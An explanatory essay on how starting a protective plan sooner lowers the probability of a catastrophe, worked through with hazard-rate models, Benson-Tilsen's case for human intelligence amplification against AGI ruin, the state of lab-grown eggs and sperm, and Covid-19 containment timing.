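# The benefit of intervening sooner: how the timing of action changes the chance of a catastrophe

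## The basic model: will the plan be finished before the catastrophe?

Some dangers would end for good if a plan were finished in time. A deflection mission could end the danger from one asteroid, and a reliable method for controlling advanced AI systems could end the danger from those systems. People can often choose when to start such a plan, and starting earlier usually requires giving something up. The benefit of intervening sooner is how much the earlier start lowers the probability of the catastrophe.

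Starting the plan n years sooner lowers the probability of catastrophe by about f times n, where f is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens around the dates when the plan would finish. If f is half a percent a year, starting four years sooner lowers the probability by about two percentage points.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), set out the model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). He was writing about ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level, and later applied the model to a plan for amplifying human intelligence. In brief, he estimated that a head start of n years cuts the probability of ruin by roughly n/2 or n/3 percent, which puts f between a third and a half of a percent a year. The same argument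 applies to any catastrophe with an uncertain date and any plan to prevent it that takes time.

Starting a 20-year plan today rather than in five years adds protection only in years 20 to 25, so f in the rule is the probability per year of a catastrophe during those years. The earlier start does not help against a catastrophe two or ten years from now, because the plan would still be unfinished.

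### The general formula

Let A be the date, in years from now, of the catastrophe if nobody carries out the plan. Let s be the date the plan starts, and let X be its completion time, which is how long it takes from then to protect against the catastrophe. The plan finishes at s + X, and it fails if A comes before that.

Nobody knows A, so write F(t) for the probability that A falls within the next t years (in statistics, the cumulative distribution of A). A plan that takes exactly X years and starts at s comes too late with probability F(X + s). Now compare an early start s₁ with a later start s₂. The two probabilities of failure differ by F(X + s₂) − F(X + s₁), which is the probability that the catastrophe falls between the two finishing dates. Every other case cancels. If the catastrophe comes before the earlier finishing date, neither start helps, and if it comes after the later one, both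 do. X is usually uncertain as well, so the last step is to average over its possible values:

gain = average over X of [F(X + s₂) − F(X + s₁)]

Over a short interval of length n, F rises by its slope f times n, so this formula reduces to the f times n rule. The formula also accounts for the two situations in which Benson-Tilsen expects a head start to matter little: when the plan would take a very long time either way, and when the possible dates of the catastrophe are spread very thinly over time.

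His simplest example, which he calls implausible, has a 1% chance of ruin in each of the next 100 years, so F rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. A 30-year plan has a 30% chance of finishing too late if it starts now, and a 40% chance if it starts in ten years. Starting ten years sooner therefore raises the chance of finishing in time by ten percentage points, and the gain is the same for a 10-year or an 80-year plan. Plans that take more than 100 years gain nothing. On average, then, each year of head start adds one percentage point times the probability that the plan takes less than about 100 years. If that probability is one half, starting ten years sooner adds five points.

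### A constant hazard

The f in the rule is the probability, as seen from today, that the catastrophe happens at a given time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In the uniform example, f stays at 1% per year for a century while the hazard rate rises. If the catastrophe has not happened by year 50, it has a 1 in 50 chance of happening in the next year, and if it has not happened by year 99, it is certain to happen in the next year.

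The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard rates over a period, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on the pace of AI development, uses an illustrative hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

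Suppose the hazard rate stays at λ a year for ever. The chance that no catastrophe has come by date t is e^(−λt), so the plan succeeds with probability

average of e^(−λ(s + X)) = e^(−λs) × average of e^(−λX)

The start date has separated from everything else. Waiting n years multiplies the chance of success by e^(−λn), which means that it loses the fraction 1 − e^(−λn) of whatever chance there was, however long the plan takes. Here is what a wait of five years does at three hazard rates:

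| Hazard rate, per year | Share of the chance lost | 20-year plan, chance of success | 60-year plan, chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 81.9%, falls to 77.9% | 54.9%, falls to 52.2% |
| 5% | 22.1% | 36.8%, falls to 28.7% | 5.0%, falls to 3.9% |
| 20% | 63.2% | 1.8%, falls to 0.7% | below 0.001% either way |

The share lost rises steadily with the hazard, but the loss in percentage points rises and then falls. For the 20-year plan, it goes from 4 points to 8 and then to about 1. A head start helps a plan of T years most when the hazard is near 1/T. At lower hazards, a plan started later would probably still finish in time, and at higher hazards, even the earlier start would probably be too late. Someone who comes to expect the catastrophe sooner may therefore have to lower their estimate of a head start's value.

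Uncertainty about the completion time slightly raises the chance of success if the average time stays the same. At a hazard of 5% a year, a plan that is equally likely to take 10 or 30 years succeeds in 41.5% of cases, against 36.8% for a plan that takes exactly 20, because finishing 10 years early raises the chance more than finishing 10 years late lowers it. The five-year wait still lowers the chance of success by 22%, which is now 9 percentage points.

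The same calculation appears in computer security, on a scale of seconds. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper from Bud Ecosystem, models a defender who has to detect an attack and then put a fix in place before the harm occurs. If harm arrives at a rate of 0.02 per second and detection at 0.10 per second, the defender prevents 83% of attacks when the fix is instantaneous and 46% when it takes 30 seconds. The delay multiplies the chance of prevention by e^(−0.6), and faster detection would not change that factor.

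In *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, Wang and Lu (2026) show precisely how special the constant hazard is. They study tasks that a catastrophe sends back to the beginning, such as an algorithm that restarts after a timeout. The chance that a single attempt finishes is the chance of success in the basic model. They first count time in steps. If the catastrophe has probability q at each step, and the task takes t steps with probability π(t), the chance of success is the sum over t of (1 − q)^t × π(t). For any other pattern of hazards, the probability of surviving t steps replaces (1 − q)^t.

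Wang and Lu then ask which hazard patterns allow one fixed discount per step for every possible task. In discrete time, the hazard must be constant from the second step onward, but the first step may differ because every task must survive that step, whenever the task starts. In one of their examples, the hazard is 1/2 at the first step and 1/4 at every later one, so each step of waiting multiplies the chance of success by 3/4. In continuous time, the hazard must be constant throughout. A plan that takes exactly x years succeeds with the probability of surviving x years, so if one discount rate fits all plans, the survival curve must be exponential.

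If the hazard is not constant, the share of the chance lost by waiting depends on the length of the plan. For a plan of known length, that share is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard between the original finishing date and the delayed one. In the uniform example, a ten-year wait always lowers the chance of finishing in time by ten percentage points. That is a seventh of the chance for a 30-year plan (70% falls to 60%) and half of it for an 80-year plan (20% falls to 10%).

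### A head start or a delay of the catastrophe

The plan succeeds if the date of the catastrophe, A, is later than s + X, the start date plus the time the plan takes. Subtracting n from s has the same effect on that comparison as adding n to A, so starting n years sooner raises the chance of success exactly as much as moving the whole distribution of A n years later. People who cannot start any earlier may be able to get the same benefit by slowing down whatever leads to the catastrophe.

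The equivalence holds only under two conditions. First, the plan has to continue at full speed during the delay. A moratorium that also stops the protective research pushes back A and s + X by the same amount, so it gains nothing. Second, the delay must not be undone later. If the paused work resumes at twice its old speed, part of the n years is lost.

The delay can also fall short of a full shift in other ways and still help just as much. An n-year delay changes the outcome only for catastrophes that would otherwise happen in the last n years before completion, so a five-year delay can begin at any time in the first 15 years of a 20-year plan and still have its full benefit. The delay also doesn't have to reduce the hazard to zero. Halving a constant hazard for ten years removes as much cumulative hazard as eliminating it for five, and any plan that finishes after those ten years benefits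 just as much.

A delay also exposes the world to other dangers for longer, which a head start does not. This added risk can be tiny compared with the reduction in the largest risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce AI risk by about 1% and raise the risk of a natural existential catastrophe by 0.0001%. The 0.0001% comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total natural risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century. Nuclear war, which the paper puts at about 1 in 1,000 per century, would add ten times as much, still negligible beside 1%. The 1% is a judgement and far less certain than the other figures.

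### When the catastrophe is only postponed

In this model, finishing the plan permanently reduces the hazard to zero. If the hazard could return, starting sooner might change when the catastrophe happens without making it any less likely in the end.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) plots the hazard rate against time. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e raised to minus the area under that curve, so it is above zero only if the area is finite, which requires the hazard rate to decline towards zero fast enough. In that case, removing a few years from the curve lowers the total risk. If the area is infinite, a catastrophe is certain either way, and removing those years only changes when it happens.

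If the hazard starts at 1% a year and declines by 2% of its value each year, the area under the curve is 0.5 and the total risk is 39%. Removing the first five years of hazard reduces the area to 0.45 and the risk to 36%. If the hazard instead stays at 1% forever, removing five years moves the expected date of the catastrophe from 100 years away to 105, but the probability that it eventually happens is still 100%. Those five years are worth having because people live through them, but f times n does not measure that benefit.

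The same reasoning applies to plans whose protection runs out. Suppose a shield lasts 30 years and the hazard is constant. If the shield starts five years sooner, it also ends five years sooner. As long as both versions fit within the century, people are exposed for 70 years either way, so the head start gains nothing. It would help only if the hazard were higher in the five years added at the start than in the five years lost at the end. Applying the f times n rule to temporary protection is probably the most common way to misuse it, because a plan that needs renewing looks much like one that is complete.

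### State risk and step risk

So far we have treated the hazard as present every year. This is true of state risks, which build up with the time spent in a dangerous condition. A step risk instead comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses asteroids as its example of a state risk, since without efforts at deflection, a collision by 2030 is more probable than one by 2029. Its clearest candidate for a step risk is AI.

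A state risk gives us a standing reason to act soon, since every further year in the dangerous condition adds risk, but a step risk creates no presumption for acting sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a series of dangerous experiments, each with its own chance of ending the world, like trigger pulls in Russian roulette. Running all of them earlier or later doesn't change the total probability of catastrophe. Only cancelling some or making them safer lowers it.

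The model can still handle a step risk if f includes the date of the step. Suppose other people will take the step once in the next 20 years, with a 5% chance of it happening in each year, and it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe unless the plan is complete. Then f is 5% times 20%, or 1% a year, and a year of head start lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the people behind the plan also control the step, they can delay it until the plan is ready. A head start then lets them take the step sooner, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only if waiting carries a state risk.

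*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario with a 75% probability of losing control over AI during a period of rapid development. Half of the cumulative hazard is state risk, which comes from having systems of a given capability in operation and so grows with time. The other half is step risk, which does not depend on how long development takes. If the same development ran at half speed and the extra time brought no improvement in safety, the state risk would double and the probability of losing control would rise from 75% to 87.5%. The purpose of slowing down is to give safety research more time, and whether this outweighs the longer exposure depends on how productive the research is.

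Stopping technological growth can be dangerous for the same reason. In a revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) start from a world that already has some risky technology, and find that risk is typically lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero.

### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that the plan's completion time and the date of the catastrophe are independent, that the plan works once it is finished, that the catastrophe is certain unless the plan is finished first, and that starting a year earlier means finishing a year earlier. Benson-Tilsen calls his assumptions simplifications that help build intuitions, "and aren't necessarily realistic".

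Independence means that neither the plan nor its progress affects when the catastrophe would come. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the plan takes 10 or 30 years and the catastrophe comes in year 15 or year 35, with even odds for each.

- If the two are independent, a start now succeeds in 75% of cases and a start in ten years in 25%, so the head start is worth 50 points.
- If the quick plan always goes with the early catastrophe, perhaps because both depend on the same technology, a start now always succeeds and a start in ten years never does. The head start is worth 100 points.
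- If the quick plan always goes with the late catastrophe, both starts succeed half the time and the head start is worth nothing.

The odds for the plan, taken alone, are the same in all three cases, and so are the odds for the catastrophe. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the correction, which is to use, for each completion time, the probability of surviving that long given that the plan finishes then. This is simple to write down but much harder to estimate for a real danger. The error can go in either direction.

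Multiplication can roughly correct for the next two assumptions. If there is a 40% chance that the catastrophe would never have come, the gain falls to 0.6 times its original value. If the finished plan has a 70% chance of working, the gain falls again to 0.7 times that, so ten points become 4.2. Anyone who estimated f directly, as a yearly probability that already allows for the catastrophe never coming, has already made the first correction and should not repeat it. A plan that gives partial protection before it is finished, or does harm of its own, needs a fuller account of the possible outcomes than multiplication provides.

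The last assumption fails whenever the world makes progress on the plan's problem without the plan, because a later start may have better tools to use. Let X₁ be the completion time after the early start and X₂ the shorter completion time after the late start. The gap between the finishing dates, (s₂ + X₂) − (s₁ + X₁), then replaces n everywhere. Suppose a plan takes 30 years if it starts now and 24 if it starts in ten years. Starting ten years earlier then brings completion forward by only four years. At a hazard of 5% a year, the late start loses 18% of the early start's chance of success, instead of the 39% it would lose if the plan took 30 years either way. If outside progress saved more than ten years, the late start would finish first and have the higher chance of success.

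The effect of a late start can be calculated when computing power is growing. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute (its stock of specialised chips and the power to run them) quadruples every year. A project that starts a year late can follow the original schedule, exactly a year behind, using an eighth of the laboratory's compute where the early project needed half. If it uses half as well, it goes faster. Assuming that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, an 18-month project that starts a year late then finishes only about five months late. A five-year project finishes roughly two weeks late, because nearly all of the work gets done in the final years, when compute is plentiful. The calculation holds only for work that more compute can speed up. Experiments that have to run one after another, and people who have to grow up or be trained, take about as long whenever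 they begin, so a plan that consists mostly of those will finish close to a year late if it starts a year late.

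## Human intelligence amplification started five or ten years sooner

Benson-Tilsen built the model for a plan to make some people far more intelligent so that they can solve AI alignment. He uses "human intelligence amplification" to mean a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius. He favours reprogenetics, in which parents use reproductive technology to choose genes for their future children. This makes the plan slow, because the children have to grow up before they can do research.

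The worked example in *The benefit of intervening sooner* measures time from when the amplification method exists. For the first 20 years, the amplified people have no chance of solving alignment. They then go through ten stages of inquiry in sequence, each taking two years on average. The stage lengths are independent, and each stage has a constant chance per unit of time of ending, so the total length of the ten stages follows an Erlang distribution. The whole plan takes 40 years on average, with a 93% chance of finishing within 50.

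The hazard of AGI ruin is a constant 5% a year. The median date is then less than 14 years away, so the catastrophe will probably come long before an average plan is complete.

### The four results

The hazard is constant, so the chance of success is the product of one factor for each part of the plan. Waiting s years for the method contributes a factor of 0.95^s, and the 20 years without progress contribute a factor of 0.95^20, or 0.358.

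Each stage is a race between two random events. The stage ends at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the catastrophe comes at a rate of 0.0513 a year, which is a 5% yearly chance expressed as a hazard rate. The stage ends first with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.0513), or 0.907. All ten stages end in time with probability 0.907^10, or 0.377. Multiplying the factors gives

chance of success = 0.95^s × 0.358 × 0.377 = 0.135 × 0.95^s

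That comes to 10.4% if the method arrives in five years, 8.1% in ten, 6.3% in 15 and 4.8% in 20. Subtracting these reproduces Benson-Tilsen's results:

| Method arrives in | Benson-Tilsen's result | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rather than 10 years | 0.023 | 0.0236 |
| 5 rather than 15 years | 0.042 | 0.0419 |
| 10 rather than 15 years | 0.018 | 0.0183 |
| 10 rather than 20 years | 0.032 | 0.0324 |

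The only discrepancy is in the first row, where he seems to have cut off the last digit instead of rounding it. The results also roughly fit his short answer that a head start of n years is worth n/2 or n/3 percent.

Every row shows a low chance of success. Even with the method in five years, the plan comes too late about nine times in ten. The gain of 2.4 percentage points, from 8.1% to 10.4%, is a relative increase of nearly 30% in the chance of success.

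The f times n rule gives almost the same answer with much less work. An average plan finishes in year 50 if the method arrives in 10 years, and in year 55 if it arrives in 15. The probability of catastrophe around then, as seen from today, is 0.35% a year, so getting the method five years sooner lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with an exact figure of 1.8. The rule's estimate is slightly low because it ignores the uncertainty about the completion time.

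With a hazard of 3% a year, getting the method in ten years instead of 15 raises the plan's chance of success from 19% to 22%, a gain of 3.1 points before rounding. Benson-Tilsen calls the example arguably optimistic because it assumes the amplified people are very likely to solve alignment within 50 years if they survive that long. If there is an even chance that they never solve it, and an even chance that AGI ruin would not have happened anyway, the gain at a 5% hazard falls from 1.8 points to less than half a point.

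### How much the hazard rate matters

A simpler comparison makes it easier to vary the hazard. Suppose the plan makes the world safe in exactly 40 years if people act now, and in 50 years if they don't. The gain from acting now is the probability that the catastrophe happens between years 40 and 50.

| Chance of catastrophe per year | No catastrophe by year 40 | No catastrophe by year 50 | Gain in points |
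|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 |
| 2.2% | 41.1% | 32.9% | 8.2 |
| 3% | 29.6% | 21.8% | 7.8 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The gain peaks at 8.2 points when the yearly chance is about 2.2%, and it stays above five points for any yearly chance between 0.7% and 5%. People whose estimates of the yearly chance differ by a factor of seven can therefore agree that starting ten years sooner gains at least five points. Above 5% the gain falls quickly, to about one point at 10% and practically nothing at 20%.

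Most people are unsure which row of the table applies. Someone who assigns 80% probability to a hazard of 10% a year and 20% to a hazard of 3% a year would expect a gain of 2.3 points, the weighted average of the gains in the two rows (0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 7.8). Two thirds of that gain comes from the 3% hazard, even though this person considers it only a quarter as likely as the 10% hazard.

Looking up the gain for the average of the two hazards, 8.6% a year, gives only 1.6 points. This is too low because time without a catastrophe is evidence for the slower scenario. If 40 years pass safely, the probability of that scenario rises from 20% to 83%, and the yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 8.6% to about 4.2%. The head start is therefore most likely to matter if AGI turns out to be slow.

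### The objection that AGI will come too soon

If AGI comes within a decade or two, children born today with a genetic advantage will still be at school or have barely started work. On this view, funding reprogenetics achieves almost nothing, and anyone who believes in amplification should look for a way to make adults more intelligent.

In his 2026 reply to the objection, Benson-Tilsen grants that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from that. Delivering the rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 is still worth about five percentage points at a hazard of 5% a year and about one point at 10%, and he regards even one point as very valuable. Under the 80/20 mixture above, the probability of AGI ruin within 20 years is 79%, yet the ten-year head start is still worth 2.3 points.

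The objection holds only for people who are both pessimistic and confident. If a constant hazard gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, the rescue in year 40 is worth 0.7 percentage points. If the chance is 40%, the same rescue is worth 8.1 points, about 12 times as much. The claim that AGI is probably coming soon covers too wide a range of beliefs to settle whether the objection holds.

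Benson-Tilsen, who publishes online as TsviBT, also thinks it is a mistake to be confident in short timelines. He argues that current systems owe most of their abilities to human-made data, and that faster coding does little for the most important research. His forecast implied a much lower hazard than the one in the worked example. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. The second range works out to an f of 0.9–1% a year, so a five-year head start for a plan that finishes in that period would be worth between four and five points. He presented these numbers as guesses, and they are now three years old. A commenter on one of his later posts expects AGI in 5 to 20 years, and adds that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk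 about even earlier dates.

In his reply, Benson-Tilsen also considers what other people are already funding. If every funder pays only for the few projects that rank highest under the common view of when AGI will arrive, projects that would help in 30 years but not in ten get no money. He considers this a bad overall portfolio even if the common view is correct. In 2026 he asked whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up amplification.

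This argument is about the cost of each percentage point, not the size of the gain, but it can still determine where money should go. For the person with the 80/20 mixture, a rival project that helps only in the fast scenario must lower the probability of ruin there by 2.9 percentage points to match the ten-year head start. Benson-Tilsen doubts that many projects can do this, because he thinks alignment is extremely hard and that AGI in five years would leave few ways to avoid ruin. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy will probably find several projects that can.

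Amplifying adults would remove the 20-year wait. In the worked example, this multiplies the chance of success by 2.8, and getting the method in five years instead of ten then adds 6.6 percentage points to that chance instead of 2.4. With a constant hazard, a year of waiting has the same effect at any stage of the plan, so an equally effective adult method gives a better chance of success if it arrives less than 20 years after the genetic one.

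Benson-Tilsen suspects that a new brain implant or drug would take decades to develop, because each experiment takes months or years and yields little data. The genetic approach can use data on large numbers of people who are already alive. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), he adds that nobody has made clear how a brain interface would greatly increase intelligence. Gene editing in adult brains still needs a way to deliver the edits, and the important periods of development would already be over. When a reader there asked whether biological methods could help in time or whether he was hoping for a pause in AI development, he said both.

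### If amplified people speed up AGI

All of these figures assume independence, which is a strong assumption here because people clever enough to solve alignment may also be clever enough to build AGI.

Benson-Tilsen has written at length on both sides of this question. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives his reasons for thinking that amplification would lower existential risk from AGI. He begins with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. He then argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, as operating successfully on a patient takes far more knowledge than injuring one with a knife. If building a safe AGI is much harder than building a dangerous one, extra intelligence should help more with the safe one, especially when the first failure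 kills everyone and trial and error is impossible.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI to do it. Smarter leaders of AI companies might understand the danger better, and they would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more able than they were. The last two effects could be weak, since intelligent people are also good at talking themselves into things, as he acknowledges.

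The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the reasons for the opposite conclusion. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him real pause. The main worry is that amplification speeds up the work that depends most on difficult new ideas, including basic research on how to build AGI. That research is also hard to regulate, because people can do it with ordinary computers. Large AI projects depend more on money and hardware, but they have the salaries and prestige to recruit gifted young people. Regulation depends on explaining the danger, negotiating, and giving people time to change their minds, and having some cleverer children would not make any of these much faster.

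Alignment research may also benefit less from extra talent than research on making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can try many ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones work. On this view, alignment researchers face problems that mostly appear only in real AGIs, and they have to understand many earlier failures before they can contribute. Alignment research would gain most from a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research would also gain from a larger number of moderately intelligent ones.

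The chance that a single stage of research ends before the catastrophe is r/(r + λ), where r is the rate at which the stage ends and λ is the hazard rate. If amplified people double both rates, the chance stays the same. Faster research helps only if r rises by a larger factor than λ. If ordinary people could never solve the problem, r is zero without amplification, so any positive value is an improvement. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether today's researchers have a realistic chance of solving alignment.

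Suppose they have none, as in the worked example, and amplified people double the yearly chance of ruin from 5% to 10% once they start their research. If the method arrives in ten years, the chance of success falls from 8.1% to 3.2%. The gain over getting it in 15 years shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.7. The gain stays positive because catastrophe is certain in this model unless the plan succeeds, so starting even a dangerous plan sooner raises the chance of success.

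Amplification can lower the chance of survival if ordinary researchers would eventually solve alignment without it. Suppose they would solve it in year 55, while amplified people, who start work in year 30, would solve it in year 50. With a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe throughout, amplification raises the chance of survival from 6.0% to 7.7%. But if the amplified people raise the yearly chance to 6.2% during their 20 years of research, the gain disappears. If they raise it to 8%, amplification lowers the chance of survival by 1.9 percentage points.

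An even smaller change is enough to cancel the gain if it starts earlier. In the same example, a yearly chance of 5.5% instead of 5% over the full 50 years would do it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that AI developers might hurry while the amplified people were still children, for fear that those people would replace them or stop their work. If the prospect of amplification instead made AGI seem less necessary and lowered the yearly chance to 4.5%, the gain would rise from 1.7 points to about 4.

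Nobody can predict the effect of amplification on AI development to within half a percentage point a year. This uncertainty matters more than any doubt about how long the research stages will take, because it affects whether the plan helps at all.

A commenter under the same post points out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is some discouraging evidence that intelligence may add little to the strategic judgement the problem requires. Benson-Tilsen argues in the first post that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, so greater ability should help with them too. That is plausible, but in the model better judgement would also have to spread before faster AI research did its damage.

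### How near the technology is in 2026

For strong reprogenetics, scientists must know which gene variants to favour, produce cells that carry many of them, and turn those cells into healthy eggs or sperm. Benson-Tilsen thinks geneticists already know enough about the variants. The other two steps are unfinished.

In vitro gametogenesis turns ordinary cells into eggs or sperm. It has worked in mice since 2016, when eggs that researchers made from skin cells produced healthy, fertile pups. The American company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned human blood cells into stem cells, and those into miniature ovaries containing primary oocytes, an early stage of the egg. The company has not yet grown the oocytes to maturity. Raj (2026) reported in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* that the company's chief executive said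 much work remained before clinical trials. When a woman asked him whether to put off freezing more of her eggs, he said that freezing them was probably still a good idea.

A team at Oregon Health & Science University took a different route, turning skin cells into eggs and fertilising them, but warned that patients would have to wait for years (AFP, *Human skin cells turned into fertilisable eggs for first time*, 2025). The researchers expect to need at least another decade to refine the technique, according to Discover's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*. Laboratory-made sperm also has unsolved scientific and safety problems, and Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, considers its commercial use premature.

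A healthy egg would be enough for fertility treatment, but amplification needs more. According to Benson-Tilsen's *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* (2026), researchers still need to make the chemical marks that control which genes are active match those of a natural egg or sperm. They also need a practical way to assemble the best chromosomes from several cells, or to make many edits in one cell, without damaging the DNA.

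Most of these methods require growing cells in the lab for months, and cells pick up mutations when they divide. After several months in culture, cells might carry hundreds of new mutations, compared with perhaps a couple of dozen in a 20-year-old man's sperm. Benson-Tilsen also notes that no one has tested whether the effects of gene variants keep adding up at very high levels of intelligence, or whether such large changes would be safe.

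The timeline depends heavily on funding. A comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly make strong genetic amplification technically possible in 5 to 10 years, after which the children would still have to grow up. Another commenter, who admits he has not looked into it, guesses about 50 years, because regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before allowing larger changes in the next. If he is right about the extra generation, it adds at least 20 years. At a hazard of 5% a year, that delay multiplies every gain in the worked example by 0.36 or less, reducing the 1.8 points to at most 0.7.

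Funding does not seem close to what the optimistic estimate requires. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million to projects on human enhancement, according to Benson-Tilsen, who advises on the grants. The estimate requires at least 50 times as much.

It is therefore doubtful that anyone could bring the method forward by five years, and the original post acknowledged that readers might find this implausible. Well-funded scientists and companies are working on many of the components for other reasons, so some of the progress will happen without the plan. If funding the work five years earlier brought the method only two years closer, from year 10 to year 8, the gain at a 5% hazard would be 0.9 points, compared with 2.4 points for the full shift from year 10 to year 5.

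Early funding is more likely to change the date if it pays for work that nobody else has a reason to do soon. Fertility companies have a strong incentive to make healthy eggs, but they can sell them without learning to assemble chromosomes from several cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks there are many such gaps, because government grants carry restrictions, investors worry about regulation, and charities worry about their reputation. If one of those neglected steps is the last to be ready, each year saved on it brings the whole method a year closer.

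## An epidemic met one week earlier

In the cases so far, waiting was harmful only because the catastrophe might come first. But an epidemic has already begun, and it keeps growing while nobody acts. Acting sooner improves the chance of stopping it altogether and, if it is too late for that, makes it smaller.

If infections double every T days, a delay of n days multiplies them by 2^(n/T). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay means 2^(7/3), or about five times as many infections when measures begin. A thousand infections become 5,000 after one week and 25,000 after two, so the second week adds about five times as many as the first.

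The same factor applies to the total number of infections in the epidemic. Suppose daily infections grow at rate r until the day measures begin and then fall at rate d. If there are I new infections that day, the total is roughly I/r + I/d. Neither r nor d depends on the starting date, so the total is proportional to I, and starting a week sooner cuts it by 80%. This holds only while most people can still catch the disease, because growth slows by itself once many are immune.

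A doubling time of three days is realistic for Covid-19 in early 2020. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, used deaths in England and Wales to estimate an initial growth rate of 0.254 a day, which means doubling every 2.7 days. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model by Yang and colleagues that gives about 41,000 cases if measures start five days early and 352,000 if they start five days late. Cases therefore grow by a factor of 8.6 over the ten-day difference, equivalent to doubling every 3.2 days.

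### The chance of stopping an outbreak

In February 2020 many countries had only a few cases and hoped to stop the virus by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, simulated outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 cases. The model gave each patient a random number of people to infect at random times, and isolating the patient prevented any infections still to come. Most patients infected few people or none, while a few infected many, as in the SARS outbreak of 2003. The researchers counted an outbreak as controlled if no new infections occurred between weeks 12 and 16 and total cases stayed below 5,000.

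The main scenario starts with 20 cases, and each patient would infect 2.5 others on average without isolation. Patients go into isolation an average of 3.8 days after their symptoms start, and 15% of transmission happens before symptoms. If health workers trace 80% of contacts, they control 89% of outbreaks. If isolation instead takes 9.1 days on average, as it did early in the Wuhan outbreak, they control 31%.

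The number of initial cases also had a large effect on the chance of controlling an outbreak. With five cases, that chance was above 50% even with modest tracing, and above 40% with none. With 40, tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of outbreaks.

An outbreak with more initial cases is harder to stop because each case starts its own chain of infections, and the outbreak ends only if every chain dies out. If one chain dies out with probability q, all N chains die out with probability q^N. The 89% for 20 cases implies that q is 0.994, which gives 79% for 40 cases, in line with the simulations. The table extends the calculation to an outbreak that grows fivefold each week before measures begin. The row for 20 cases comes from the simulations and the others from the formula.

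| Cases when measures begin | Chance of control, isolation after 3.8 days | Chance of control, isolation after 9.1 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 79% |
| 20, a week later | 89% | 31% |
| 100, two weeks later | 56% | 0.3% |
| 500, three weeks later | 5% | practically zero |

With quick isolation, the first week of waiting cuts the remaining chance of success by 9%, the second by 37% and the third by 90%. Under a constant hazard, each week would cut it by the same percentage. The third week also brings the largest drop in percentage points, at 51. With slow isolation, most of the loss comes in the first week.

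The table probably overstates how well late starts work, because the model sets no limit on how many contacts health workers can trace. Hellewell and colleagues point out that 100 cases with 20 contacts each would mean tracing 2,000 people. If that overwhelms the tracers, patients wait longer for isolation, and the outbreak moves from the middle column towards the right-hand one. The model also assumes that isolation works perfectly and that everyone with symptoms is eventually reported. If 10% of infections cause no symptoms, the 89% falls to 37%.

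Real outbreaks provide only weak evidence on this. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review of 32 studies, rates the observational evidence for contact tracing as very uncertain, though it all points in the same direction. The reviewers cautiously conclude that health workers have two or three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of the patient's contacts.

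### The size of an epidemic already under way

By mid-March 2020, containment had failed in both the United States and Britain. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how fast the virus spread in each American county from 15 March, then simulated the epidemic with the same sequence of transmission rates starting one or two weeks earlier. In the preprint, starting a week earlier would have avoided 57% of reported infections and 54% of deaths (about 35,000) by 3 May. Starting two weeks earlier would have avoided 89% of both.

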